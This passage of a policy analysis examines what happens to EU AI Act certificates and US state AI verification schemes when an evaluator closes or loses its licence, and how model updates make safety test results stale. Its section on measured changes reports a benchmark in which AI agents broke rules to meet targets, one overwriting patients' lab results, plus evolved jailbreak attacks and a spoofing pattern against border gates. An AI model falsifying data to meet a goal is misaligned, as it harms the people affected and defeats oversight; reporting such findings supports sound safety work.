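Article 36 does not oblige a notified body to take over another's certificates, and a notified body has good reasons to refuse. The successor immediately becomes responsible for systems it has never tested, and it may not have the old test records. After a suspension, restriction or withdrawal of the evaluator's designation, the notifying authority must ensure that the evaluator's files are kept. It must also provide them on request to other member states' notifying authorities and to market surveillance authorities,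 but Article 36 does not mention giving them to the successor.

Few firms may be qualified to take over a certificate. A notified body can assess only the types of system for which it has a designation, so a specialist in toys or lifts could not certify the border gates. DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced in March that it was the first body accredited for AI biometric systems under the Act. Accreditation is not the same as designation as a notified body, but the announcement shows how new this market is. More firms will probably enter before December 2027, but a developer should still find out, before its evaluator gets into trouble, whether a second firm could do the work.

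If no other evaluator agrees to take over the certificate after the original one closes or has its designation withdrawn, the certificate becomes invalid, however good the system is. After a suspension, the certificate can remain valid without a new evaluator if the authority confirms that there is no risk, or if the suspended evaluator can still oversee it.

The developer can then start a new assessment from scratch, but this may take too long. If it has fully applied the harmonized standards, it may be able to assess its own system instead, since the law gives biometric developers that choice. That would be a strange result, because self-assessment would replace an independent certificate just when outsiders have more reason to worry. Self-assessment may also be unavailable for some time, as the European Union gave delays in preparing the standards as one reason for postponing the requirements.

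The Omnibus offers a better arrangement for certain systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and has a notified body carry it out. The Commission can immediately dismiss a body that does the work badly. Article 36 does not cover what then happens to the certificates, because being dismissed from a task is different from losing a designation. But the Commission has to find someone else to do the work, whereas nobody has that duty toward the developer of the border gates.

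Losing the certificate does not by itself switch off the gates, and the authorities' power to order a recall is a separate matter.

### Updates and security fixes with nobody to approve them

A certificate can last up to four years for a biometric system or another listed use, and up to five for a system in a regulated product, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. The developer can have it extended after a reassessment, by up to the same length each time. A notified body can also add a supplement, which is valid only as long as the certificate. If the evaluator recorded its approval of the border system's first three updates in supplements, those approvals end when the certificate does.

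When a system stops meeting the requirements, the evaluator must suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline the evaluator sets. If the evaluator closes, nobody has this duty until a successor takes over.

Changes to the system are a more immediate problem, because the developer needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, this is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Jacobs and colleagues add that this applies even if the system stays in use with its current owner. A developer may therefore be able to continue its quarterly updates if it described them in the original assessment, with limits on what each could change. Otherwise, it has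 to argue that each update leaves compliance unaffected.

A security fix is the hardest case, because it is urgent and usually unplanned. Suppose that in month 11 a researcher finds that a pattern printed on a pair of glasses lets impostors through the gates, and the developer retrains the model to stop them. Nobody foresaw this fix at month 0, and it directly concerns the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The fix might also make the gates reject more genuine travellers. The definition does not make clear whether a change that improves compliance "affects" it, and the evaluator that could have given an opinion has closed. The developer can install the fix and risk running a modified system without a valid assessment, or wait and leave the gates vulnerable to a known attack.

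A successor body, if there is one, could settle the question, but Article 36 does not specify whether the successor can amend another body's certificate before finishing its own full assessment. A suspension can be worse, because the authority may have kept the certificates valid by confirming that nobody will amend them in the meantime. A fix that needs an amendment then has to wait until the suspension ends.

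In most cases the developer should probably install the fix, keep the test results and tell the national authority, because a working attack is usually more dangerous than an unapproved patch. But the developer would take a legal risk, since nothing in Article 36 protects it. It could reduce that risk by including emergency fixes, and the tests each must pass, in the original assessment, so that it can later argue they were planned.

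### The border gates month by month

Suppose the evaluator issues the border system's certificate on January 1, 2028, about a month after the requirements begin to apply to biometric systems, and closes ten months later.

| Month | Date | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | November 1, 2027 | Last day for the evaluator to announce the closure, if it planned it |
| 0 | January 1, 2028 | The evaluator issues a four-year certificate, the longest the Act allows |
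| 3, 6, 9 | April to October 2028 | The evaluator approves three updates |
| 10 | November 1, 2028 | The evaluator closes. The certificate stays valid only if a successor has confirmed in writing that it will take responsibility |
| 12, 15, 18 | January to July 2029 | Three more updates fall due |
| 19 | August 1, 2029 | The nine months run out. The successor must have finished its full assessment |
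| 22 | November 1, 2029 | If the rules on withdrawal apply from month 10, the successor's assessment is due, and on the shorter reading any extension ends |
| 31 | August 1, 2030 | On the longer reading, the last possible extension ends |
| 48 | January 1, 2032 | The certificate would have expired if the evaluator had stayed in business |

If the evaluator had planned its closure, it should have told the developer two months before issuing the certificate, when the developer could still have chosen another firm. An evaluator that collapses without warning only has to tell its clients as soon as possible, so the developer may have no time to find a successor before the certificate is in doubt. The agency should therefore ask for the successor's letter at month 10, because if it waits until month 19, it may discover that the certificate was invalid all along.

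The successor also has to assess a system that keeps changing. If it tests the version installed at month 12 and finishes at month 19, the developer will have released updates at months 15 and 18, and the new certificate will describe a version no longer in use. The developer could avoid this by postponing both updates and releasing only urgent security fixes until the assessment is finished.

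## What protection survives under American state laws

The main American state laws and bills on AI verification have no equivalent of Europe's nine-month rule for orphaned certificates. Most also make verification voluntary. Verification mainly gives a developer a better defense in court if its system injures someone. If the evaluator loses its license or closes, the developer needs to know whether it can still use that defense.

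| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Compulsory? | Effect if an injured person sues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio, House Bill 628 | Bill, unlikely to pass this year | No | The court presumes that the defendant is not liable |
| California, SB 813 | Law, with procedures due by January 1, 2028 | No | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| California, AB 1405 | Law, with a registry due by January 1, 2029 | Auditors must register | No rule |
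| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes, for the largest developers | No special effect |
| Connecticut, pilot program | Law, running from July 2027 to June 2030 | No | Verification is admissible evidence in some cases |
| Virginia | Law that orders a study | No scheme yet | None |

### Ohio's presumption against liability

Developers would have the most to lose in Ohio, where a bill would give them more protection than any of the other schemes. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would let the state's attorney general license IVOs to verify that AI systems keep particular risks at an acceptable level. A House committee held three hearings on the bill in March 2026 but had not approved it by May, when the legislature's website last showed its progress (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*). Trau (2026) reported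 on November 9, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI. The bill is still worth studying, both for the protection it offers and because Virginia's senate considered a very similar licensing system.

Under the bill, a court would presume that a defendant is not liable for an injury or property damage if three conditions hold. A licensed IVO must have verified the system "at the time" of the injury. The injury must come from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. If the license covers only one part of the market, the system must belong to that part.

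The injured person can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". That evidence has to show that the defendant did at least one of six things, and that this caused the injury:

- acted intentionally, willfully or recklessly
- misled the IVO to get the verification
- broke a commitment to the IVO
- failed to meet a condition of the verification
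- hid new risks or important changes from the IVO
- ignored corrections that the IVO had ordered

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a careless developer with a valid verification would often be close to immune.

The attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if its plan for verifying systems is misleading, if the IVO seriously departs from that plan, or if it loses its independence from the AI industry. Even without misconduct by the IVO, the attorney general must revoke the license if technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete or if a system it verified has caused material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent.

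The rule on harm would penalize good evaluators as well as bad ones. A verified system's risk is acceptably low, but not zero. Suppose an IVO has 40 clients, and each client's system has an independent 2% chance of causing such a harm in a given year. The chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so an IVO that did everything right would more likely than not face revocation within a year. The attorney general may first let it "cure" the problem if the public interest requires this, but it is hard to see how an IVO could cure an injury that has already happened.

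### Does the presumption end with the license?

The bill has no rule for existing verifications when an IVO loses its license. A court would have to decide what it means for a system to be "verified by a licensed independent verification organization at the time" of an injury.

On one reading, the IVO must still have its license on the day of the injury, so every client loses the presumption on the day of revocation. The bill supports this reading by defining an IVO as an organization that the attorney general has licensed, so an organization that loses its license is no longer an IVO. The bill also treats verification as continuing work, since an IVO has to verify the "ongoing mitigation" of risks and monitor its clients.

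The other reading is that the IVO needed a license only when it did the work, and the verification lasts until somebody revokes it. The condition covering risks that the IVO "was licensed to verify" and "did verify" fits this reading well. The bill also lists four reasons why an IVO must revoke a verification. All four are failures by the developer or the company using the system, so loss of the IVO's license is not one of them. When the attorney general rejects a change to an IVO's plan, the IVO has 30 days to consider whether it must reassess systems it assessed under the previous plan. The drafters considered past verifications in that case and chose a review over automatic cancellation.

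Fairness also favors survival in some cases. A developer that cooperated fully would otherwise lose its defense because another client's system hurt somebody.

But if the presumption survived, it would become harder to overcome after the IVO disappeared. The grounds for overcoming it include hiding new risks from the IVO and ignoring corrections the IVO orders, which a developer can hardly do once the IVO no longer exists. The duty to revoke verifications applies only to licensed IVOs, and the bill sets no expiry date for a verification. A developer could therefore keep its protection for years with nobody monitoring the system, and would have little legal reason to pay a successor. Even if the attorney general had revoked the license because the IVO was a sham, the injured person could not use that fact to overcome the presumption, since all six grounds concern the defendant's conduct.

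*H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), by the legislature's research staff, restates the condition without the word "licensed" and does not discuss how revocation affects existing verifications.

The better reading seems to be that the presumption ends with the license, mainly because a defense based on continuing oversight makes little sense once the oversight has stopped. The rule is still harsh because the bill gives the developer no grace period to find a new evaluator. It also treats all revocations alike, although a sham plan casts far more doubt on old verifications than one unlucky accident does. A court could reasonably decide either way, but a developer would be unwise to count on keeping the presumption.

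### An injury one day after revocation

The presumption covers only personal injury and property damage, and a traveller whom the border gates wrongly reject is more likely to lose time or miss a flight. A better example is a hypothetical company that makes self-driving warehouse vehicles. A licensed IVO has verified that the vehicles keep the risk of collisions acceptably low. On June 1 the attorney general revokes the IVO's license because another client's vehicle injured someone in April. On June 2 one of the company's own vehicles hits a visiting delivery driver and breaks the driver's leg.

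| What happened | If the presumption ends with the license | If the verification survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The collision was on May 31, before the revocation | The presumption applies | The presumption applies |
| The collision was on June 2, and the company had carelessly set the braking distance too short | No presumption, so the driver can win by proving an ordinary case | The presumption applies, and carelessness alone does not overcome it |
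| The collision was on June 2, and the company had hidden a braking fault from the IVO | No presumption, so the driver can win by proving an ordinary case | The driver can overcome the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the hidden fault caused the injury |

If the presumption has ended, evidence that makes it 60% likely the company was careless is enough for the driver to prove carelessness under the usual civil standard. If the verification survives, even certain proof of carelessness would not be enough, unless the company also did something on the bill's list, such as breaking a commitment to the IVO about braking distances.

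The client whose vehicle caused the April injury keeps the presumption for that injury under either reading, because the IVO still had its license in April. If the presumption ends with the license, the accident that led to the revocation remains covered, while clients who had nothing to do with it lose their protection starting June 1.

An IVO can also close without having its license revoked. The bill provides for annual renewal fees, so the license would presumably lapse when the IVO stopped paying, but the bill has no rule on giving up a license early. For some months, the IVO's clients might still have a valid presumption while no one monitored their systems. The attorney general could end this by revoking the license for failure to monitor, but only after noticing that monitoring had stopped.

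### California's evidence rule and auditor registry

Fathom, an organization that testified for Ohio's bill, also sponsored California's SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California law is much less generous to developers. The July version of the bill would have set up a commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives that work to the state's Government Operations Agency instead. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes the commission, but the enacted text on the same page omits it.

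The agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, by January 1, 2028. The procedures must cover violations of standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and other conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Unlike Ohio's bill, the law does not make revocation automatic, and its list does not include harm caused by a client's system. Losing a designation in California should therefore be better evidence of the quality of the IVO's work than losing one under Ohio's bill.

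If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The provision does not mention whether the auditor was designated, either during the audit or at the time of the injury.

The law has no rule on audits done before a designation ended, but its wording suggests they remain relevant evidence. If the warehouse collision had happened in California, the company could probably still tell the jury about its audit. The driver's lawyer could respond by telling the jury why the agency ended the designation. If the IVO had not followed the standard, the lawyer could argue that the provision does not apply at all. A cybersecurity lapse a year after the audit would be a much weaker objection.

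AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, does more to preserve the evidence behind an audit. It covers audits of the controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, auditors must register with the agency before offering or conducting such an audit. The auditor must give its client a signed and dated report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, along with the documents needed to show how it reached those results, and must keep this material for at least ten years.

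If the auditor closes in the second year, its duty to keep records may be of little use, because the law does not require anyone to take over the records. But the client should already have the important documents. Licensed accountants are an exception, since they can meet the reporting requirements by covering the same subjects and following their profession's standards. A client who hires an accounting firm should ask for the underlying documents in the contract.

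Under AB 1405, the agency can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the law, but must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. A removed auditor cannot conduct new audits of this kind. The bill has no rule on audits the auditor has already completed, and nobody has to tell the auditor's clients about the notice or the removal. A client could keep relying on an audit for months while the agency and the auditor argue over whether the auditor is fit to practice.

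The agency also has to collect reports of misconduct and keep them for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years. These reports could later help explain why an evaluator disappeared and which audits to doubt. But the law requires the agency to share them only with other state agencies that need them for enforcement, so a buyer may never see them.

### Illinois and the auditor who leaves halfway

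Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets an effective date of January 1, 2027, as DLA Piper reports, although Cooley gives January 1, 2028. Annual audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The audits apply to developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

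The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law's rules on managing catastrophic risks, such as publishing a safety framework and complying with it. A favorable report does not certify a model or create a presumption in court. Cooley warned that an audit's findings could become evidence in litigation, so a report that exposes weaknesses may help a plaintiff.

Illinois does not license auditors, but it requires them to have relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the law relies on a profession that does not exist. Without such a profession, it is also harder to replace an auditor at short notice.

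If the auditor closes after delivering its report, the developer has met that year's requirement and needs a new auditor only for the next one. The law does not require a repeat audit if the first later proves deficient. But it prohibits materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that keeps quoting a report it knows to be worthless would have trouble claiming good faith.

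A developer whose auditor collapses halfway through the work could still be penalized. The developer has met the law's requirement to "annually retain" an auditor, but the penalties apply to a developer that fails to have a third party "perform" the audit. They can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, depending on severity. The law has no grace period for finding a replacement, although the attorney general decides whether to sue and would probably be lenient with a developer that hired a new auditor quickly.

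The new auditor may also have to start again. For security reasons, a developer can stop an auditor from copying, keeping or removing documents, and can restrict its notes. The developer must keep the full final report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years, but the law does not require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers. If the auditor disappears before it finishes the report, there may be almost nothing to hand over. DLA Piper found no explicit right for state officials to see an unredacted report, so they are poorly placed to fill the gap.

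### When the legal scheme itself ends

A verification can also lose its legal value while the evaluator is still doing good work, and Connecticut has set a date for this. Its governor signed an online safety law on May 11, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an April analysis of the Senate's version, describes a pilot program in which the state's consumer protection commissioner can approve up to five IVOs. The program runs from July 1, 2027, to June 30, 2030.

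Under that version, a defendant can use a verification as evidence only when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, and only for the risks the verification covers. A defendant who acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored its corrections cannot use it. In state enforcement cases, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption.

The commissioner may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval after a verified model causes harm, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's program. This is a better rule than Ohio's, because the IVO with 40 clients would not lose its approval over one unlucky accident. The analysis describes no rule for verifications issued before a revocation. The commissioner could add one to the agreement that each IVO has to sign, which must already include procedures for suspending or revoking a verification.

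Unless the legislature extends the pilot, all approved IVOs will lose their role on the day it ends. The analysis does not cover whether a defendant could still use an old verification after that. The question could arise even for an injury in 2029, because a lawsuit may take more than a year to reach trial.

Virginia has no verifications to protect because it did not enact its proposed licensing scheme. The January draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) had revocation grounds like Ohio's but no presumption against liability. It dealt more fully with past verifications. An IVO had to consider reassessing systems it had already verified if a change to its methods revealed that they might no longer be safe enough, and revoke or restrict their verifications where appropriate. It also had to keep its assessment records for ten years. But the draft gave both duties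 to the IVO, so neither would have helped much after it closed. In February a Senate committee replaced the licensing scheme with a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, the version that became law, only provides for a legislative commission to examine whether such a scheme is feasible.

Congress could disrupt the state schemes too. In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft under which the federal government would license IVOs to audit the largest developers, according to DLA Piper. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That ban would probably cover Illinois's audits, because they apply to companies that train frontier models. It is less clear whether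 it would cover California's rule on evidence, which applies to lawsuits over harm. The draft has no legal force, so large developers still need to have an auditor ready for Illinois by January 2028.

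## Judging how far the old test results still describe the system

A certificate can remain legally valid after the version it describes has gone out of use. If the border agency's evaluator closes at month 10 and a successor takes over, the certificate may stay valid under European law until month 19. But the evaluator tested the version installed at month 0, which the developer has since replaced three times. The agency therefore has to judge the *staleness* of the old results, meaning how much less relevant they have become because the system, its use or the threats to it have changed since the test.

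Researchers have paid little attention to whether old test results still describe a system. Of the 262 papers on validating AI agents classified in *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), 105 are mainly about how agents behave and only 14 are mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time.

### What makes a result stale

The most obvious reason old test results may no longer describe a system is that its model has been retrained. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can tell by inspecting the new weights whether an old error rate still holds.

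A developer can also change a system's behavior without changing the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to a model's standing instructions, the filters that block unsafe output, the documents and tools the model can reach, and the routing that decides which model answers a request. Switching a model's reasoning mode can also affect safety, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares the Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. In the border system, the developer might lower the similarity score at which the gates treat two faces as the same person, which would let through more genuine travellers but also more impostors.

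A system can also stay the same while its use changes. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that one finding supports the next only if the two match in five respects: the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If they differ in any of these, someone has to supply evidence that the first finding still supports the second. Suppose the agency moves some gates from an airport used mostly by business travellers to an outdoor ferry terminal used by families. The software is identical, but the population now includes many more children and the lighting is different. The old error rates may still hold there, but the agency has no evidence that they do.

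A test result can become outdated even if the system and its use stay the same, because attackers improve. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, points out that attackers respond to a system and its defenses, so a misuse test holds only for the version tested and the effort the testers put in. If the evaluator tried to fool the gates with printed photographs and rubber masks, the result is weak evidence of how the gates would handle an attack that somebody invents in month 8.

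Test methods also improve, and a better method can show that an old figure was wrong all along. For example, the first version of *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. Many of the answers counted this way were harmless, so the method overstated the rate of harmful answers by two to three times for attacks tested on the model they were developed against, and by six to sixteen times for the same attacks on other generations.

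Going stale in this way doesn't mean a certificate was wrongly issued, because the evaluator may have used the best method available at the time. But the agency can't just compare an old figure with a new one from a different test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about whether further training had made a model less safe could change depending on which test was used and which judge scored the answers. To find out what an update did, the agency needs to run the same test on the old and new versions. It can then assess separately whether that test is still good enough.

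### Measured changes after updates

The best recent evidence comes from language models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in 40 simulated work situations where breaking a rule was the easiest way to hit a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 met the medical criteria. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so they would qualify. Each situation came in two wordings, one of which explicitly demanded the result. A panel of AI judges scored each run from 0 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a 3 or higher as a deliberate violation.

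When an older and a newer model from each of nine product families were tested in the same situations, the newer model had a higher violation rate in four families and a lower one in five. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT's from 6.3% to 21.2%. A certificate requiring a rate below 10% would have been valid for GPT-5.1 but not for GPT-5.5.

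The Gemma study used an automated search to evolve new attacks against four generations of the model. The share of attacks that succeeded rose and then fell across the generations, though with only three runs per model, the direction is more reliable than the exact figures. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation worked on another. An agency that reruns the attacks from the original test on a new version may therefore get a very good score that is only weak evidence of the new version's safety.

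Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, can also weaken safety. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, two models fine-tuned for medicine both scored lower than the general-purpose models they were based on.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | Rule violations | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Rule violations | 6.3% | 21.2% |
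| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | Successful attacks | 19.0% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Successful attacks | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for medicine | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for medicine | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 |

Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, and the operator may not notice either change. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while three others became less safe. In the experiments reported in *SPQR* (2025), harmful behavior returned after harmless-looking fine-tuning, but output quality often stayed the same or improved, so an operator that monitored only quality would often have thought the update had gone well.

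An average can also hide a change. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four model families in two phases. Attacks on the GPT models succeeded 8 percentage points more often in the second phase, but that average combined a rise of 18 points for attacks that used images with a fall of 4 points for text-only attacks. Someone who retested with text alone would have concluded that the newer model was safer.

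The timing of the tests matters for the same reason. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked how often AI-written code works but is insecure. In three model families, the newest version was better than the first, but a version in between was worse than the first, and comparing only the first and newest would miss it. If the border agency tests only at months 0 and 19, it could likewise miss a faulty version that ran from month 9 to month 12 and let impostors through.

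These results show that an update can make a tested claim false, but not how often this happens to a face-matching system. Most of the comparisons are also between whole generations of a model, which usually differ more than consecutive quarterly versions do.

### An age check that changed during the study

*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (November 2026) comes closer to the border example because it tests whether AI can judge a personal characteristic from a recording. Companies use age checks to decide which users should get protections meant for children. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues played recordings of 278 children, all under 13, to general-purpose AI models and asked each model how old the speaker was, and whether the speaker was over 13 or over 18. Depending on the model and the recordings, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers wrongly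 put a child over 13.

In May 2026, partway through the study, OpenAI retired one of the models and replaced it with a successor. The old model had refused to answer the over-13 question 94% of the time on one set of recordings. The successor refused on all 924 attempts across three sets, including that one. When asked for an age, it sometimes replied that it was ready to help and asked for the recording, which the researchers had already sent. A product's error rate on these recordings is 0% if it treats every refusal as a sign that the user is a child, and 100% if it treats every refusal as a sign that the user is an adult.

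This is weaker evidence of lost accuracy than it may seem, because the old model was already almost useless on those recordings. The old model worked much better on a second collection, of classroom conversations, but the researchers never ran the successor on it. They also couldn't rule out a technical fault that kept the sound from reaching the successor. Even so, any company that had validated its age check on the old model would have had to validate it again, because that model was gone.

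The study's second problem came from the software that packaged the recordings for Google's Gemini, not from the models. The software encoded the recordings twice, so Gemini received gibberish. Gemini still gave confident answers, and estimated the children's average age at 36.8 when the true average was 7.4. With a newer version of the software, its estimate for one seven-year-old dropped from 48 to 7. There was no error message, and the researchers spent months testing other explanations.

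Stewart and colleagues conclude that companies should "treat certification as perishable". A safety claim should name the exact model service and the test date, and the company should repeat the test on a schedule. They also recommend testing the whole path from the input to the answer. For the border gates, that path includes the camera, the image-compression software and the passport reader, any of which the developer could update without changing the face-matching model.

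### How quickly the border certificate loses value

Since nobody has measured the risk for quarterly face-matching updates, the border agency has to assume a figure. Suppose each update has a 15% chance of undoing one particular claim, for example that the gates accept no more than 1 impostor in 1,000. Suppose also that the updates are independent, so that what happens in one doesn't affect the chances in the next. The claim then survives one update with probability 0.85, and *n* updates with probability 0.85ⁿ:

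- After three updates, at month 10, it is 0.85³ ≈ 61%.
- After six updates, at month 19, it is 0.85⁶ ≈ 38%.
- After sixteen updates, or four years' worth, it is 0.85¹⁶ ≈ 7%.

Testing the claim after each update changes this a great deal. Suppose the test, like the sound evaluator's in the earlier example, passes 95% of the versions that meet the requirement and 10% of those that don't.

| Updates so far | No tests since month 0 | One test now, passed | A test after every update, all passed |
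| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (month 10) | 61% | 94% | 98% |
| 6 (month 19) | 38% | 85% | 98% |
| 16 (four years) | 7% | 43% | 98% |

The third column comes from Bayes' rule. At month 10, for example, it is (0.61 × 0.95) ÷ (0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.10) ≈ 94%. In the last column, each passed test brings the probability back to about 98% before the next update lowers it again, so the risk doesn't build up.

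Passing a single late test is much less reassuring than passing regular ones, because the claim has probably failed by then and any test misses a few failures. At month 19, the system has only about a 42% chance of passing. The drawback of regular testing is that a little under one update in five would fail, and about a quarter of those failures would be false alarms.

The border system's original evaluator approved the updates at months 3, 6 and 9 without repeating the full test. If those lighter reviews caught half of the updates that broke the claim and never rejected a good one, the probability that an approved update left the claim intact is 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 92%. The probability that the claim still holds after all three is 78%. If nobody reviews the next three updates after the evaluator closes, that probability falls to 48% by month 19.

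All of these figures depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk per update. At 5%, the claim would have an 86% chance of still holding after three updates and a 44% chance after sixteen. Li and colleagues found clear deterioration in two of nine families, or 22%, but they compared generations of language models, and a higher violation rate invalidates a certificate only if it crosses the certificate's limit. The agency could get a better estimate by using the developer's records to count how many past updates failed internal tests.

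### Why the updates may not be independent

The calculation treats a broken claim as broken for good, so the 7% is the chance that no update has ever undone the claim. A later update may repair it, as Gemma 4 appears to have done for some of the weaknesses of Gemma 3. Suppose each update has a 35% chance of repairing a broken claim. The probability that the claim holds is then 74% after three updates and about 70% after six, and it stays at 70% from then on. In the earlier example, 70% was also the share of systems that were safe before anyone had tested them. On these assumptions, the agency learns almost nothing from a test done six updates ago, but this doesn't mean the system is probably unsafe.

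The risk also depends on the developer, and the agency may not know which kind it is dealing with. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 5% risk per update, and half are careless, with a 25% risk. The average risk is still 15%, but the chance that the claim holds through sixteen updates is 23%, because it often does so with careful developers. Past results then help predict future ones, because if reliable tests show that the claim held through the first three updates, the chance that the developer is careful rises from 50% to 67%.

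Other kinds of dependence between updates raise the risk. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that damage to safety builds up when a developer fine-tunes a model for one field after another, which would make the tenth update riskier than the first. The size of an update also matters. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of models used to judge search results often lost abilities after a major overhaul, and less often as the developer refined the design. The paper did not study safety, but the same pattern is plausible elsewhere. A complete redesign of the border system at month 12 might carry more risk than the three previous updates combined.

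The tests may not be independent either. The 98% in the table is based on the assumption that a fault missed after one update has an independent chance of being caught after the next. But if the agency always runs the same test, it may keep missing the same faults. If the test can never detect a tenth of all faults, the chance that the claim still holds after sixteen passes is only about 75%. The agency therefore has a good reason to change some of the test material between updates.

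### Tying each result to the parts it depends on

Retesting everything after every change would be slow and expensive, so several authors have proposed rules for deciding which changes matter. These rules specify *invalidation triggers*, events after which people should stop relying on a test result or reconsider whether to rely on it.

The most detailed proposal is Srivastava's R-BED. It includes a register with an entry for each piece of evidence, which records the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the conditions, the owner, a date for review and, if needed, an expiry date. The entry also lists the components the result depends on and grades each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When somebody changes a component, the register gives the effect on the evidence:

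| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the result for a new decision until someone repeats the test, though it can support an existing approval until a fixed deadline. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so a developer gains nothing by leaving the list blank.

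The rate at which the border system accepts impostors depends critically on its face-matching model. If each quarterly retraining counts as a minor change, the month-0 result for that rate has needed a retest since month 3. A result about how quickly the gate's doors close could depend on the model only peripherally, in which case it would still be valid at month 10 and the agency would keep that part of its evidence.

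R-BED does not model the combined effect of many small patches, which is where the border agency needs help, although Srivastava advises organizations to limit how much change can accumulate. Under the default table, a developer could make sixteen small changes to a merely relevant component without triggering a review, and it has an incentive to call its changes small. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated any part of the method in practice. The main example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. When its model undergoes a major change, one of four pieces of evidence becomes invalid, one needs a retest, one needs a review and one is unaffected.

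Aviation has rules that regulators actually enforce. DO-330 is a standard for software tools that engineers use when they certify aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes its rules on when a tool has to qualify again:

- If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged, it can be reused without requalification.
- If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
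- If the tool itself has changed, it must qualify again, but an impact analysis can limit the work to the parts affected.

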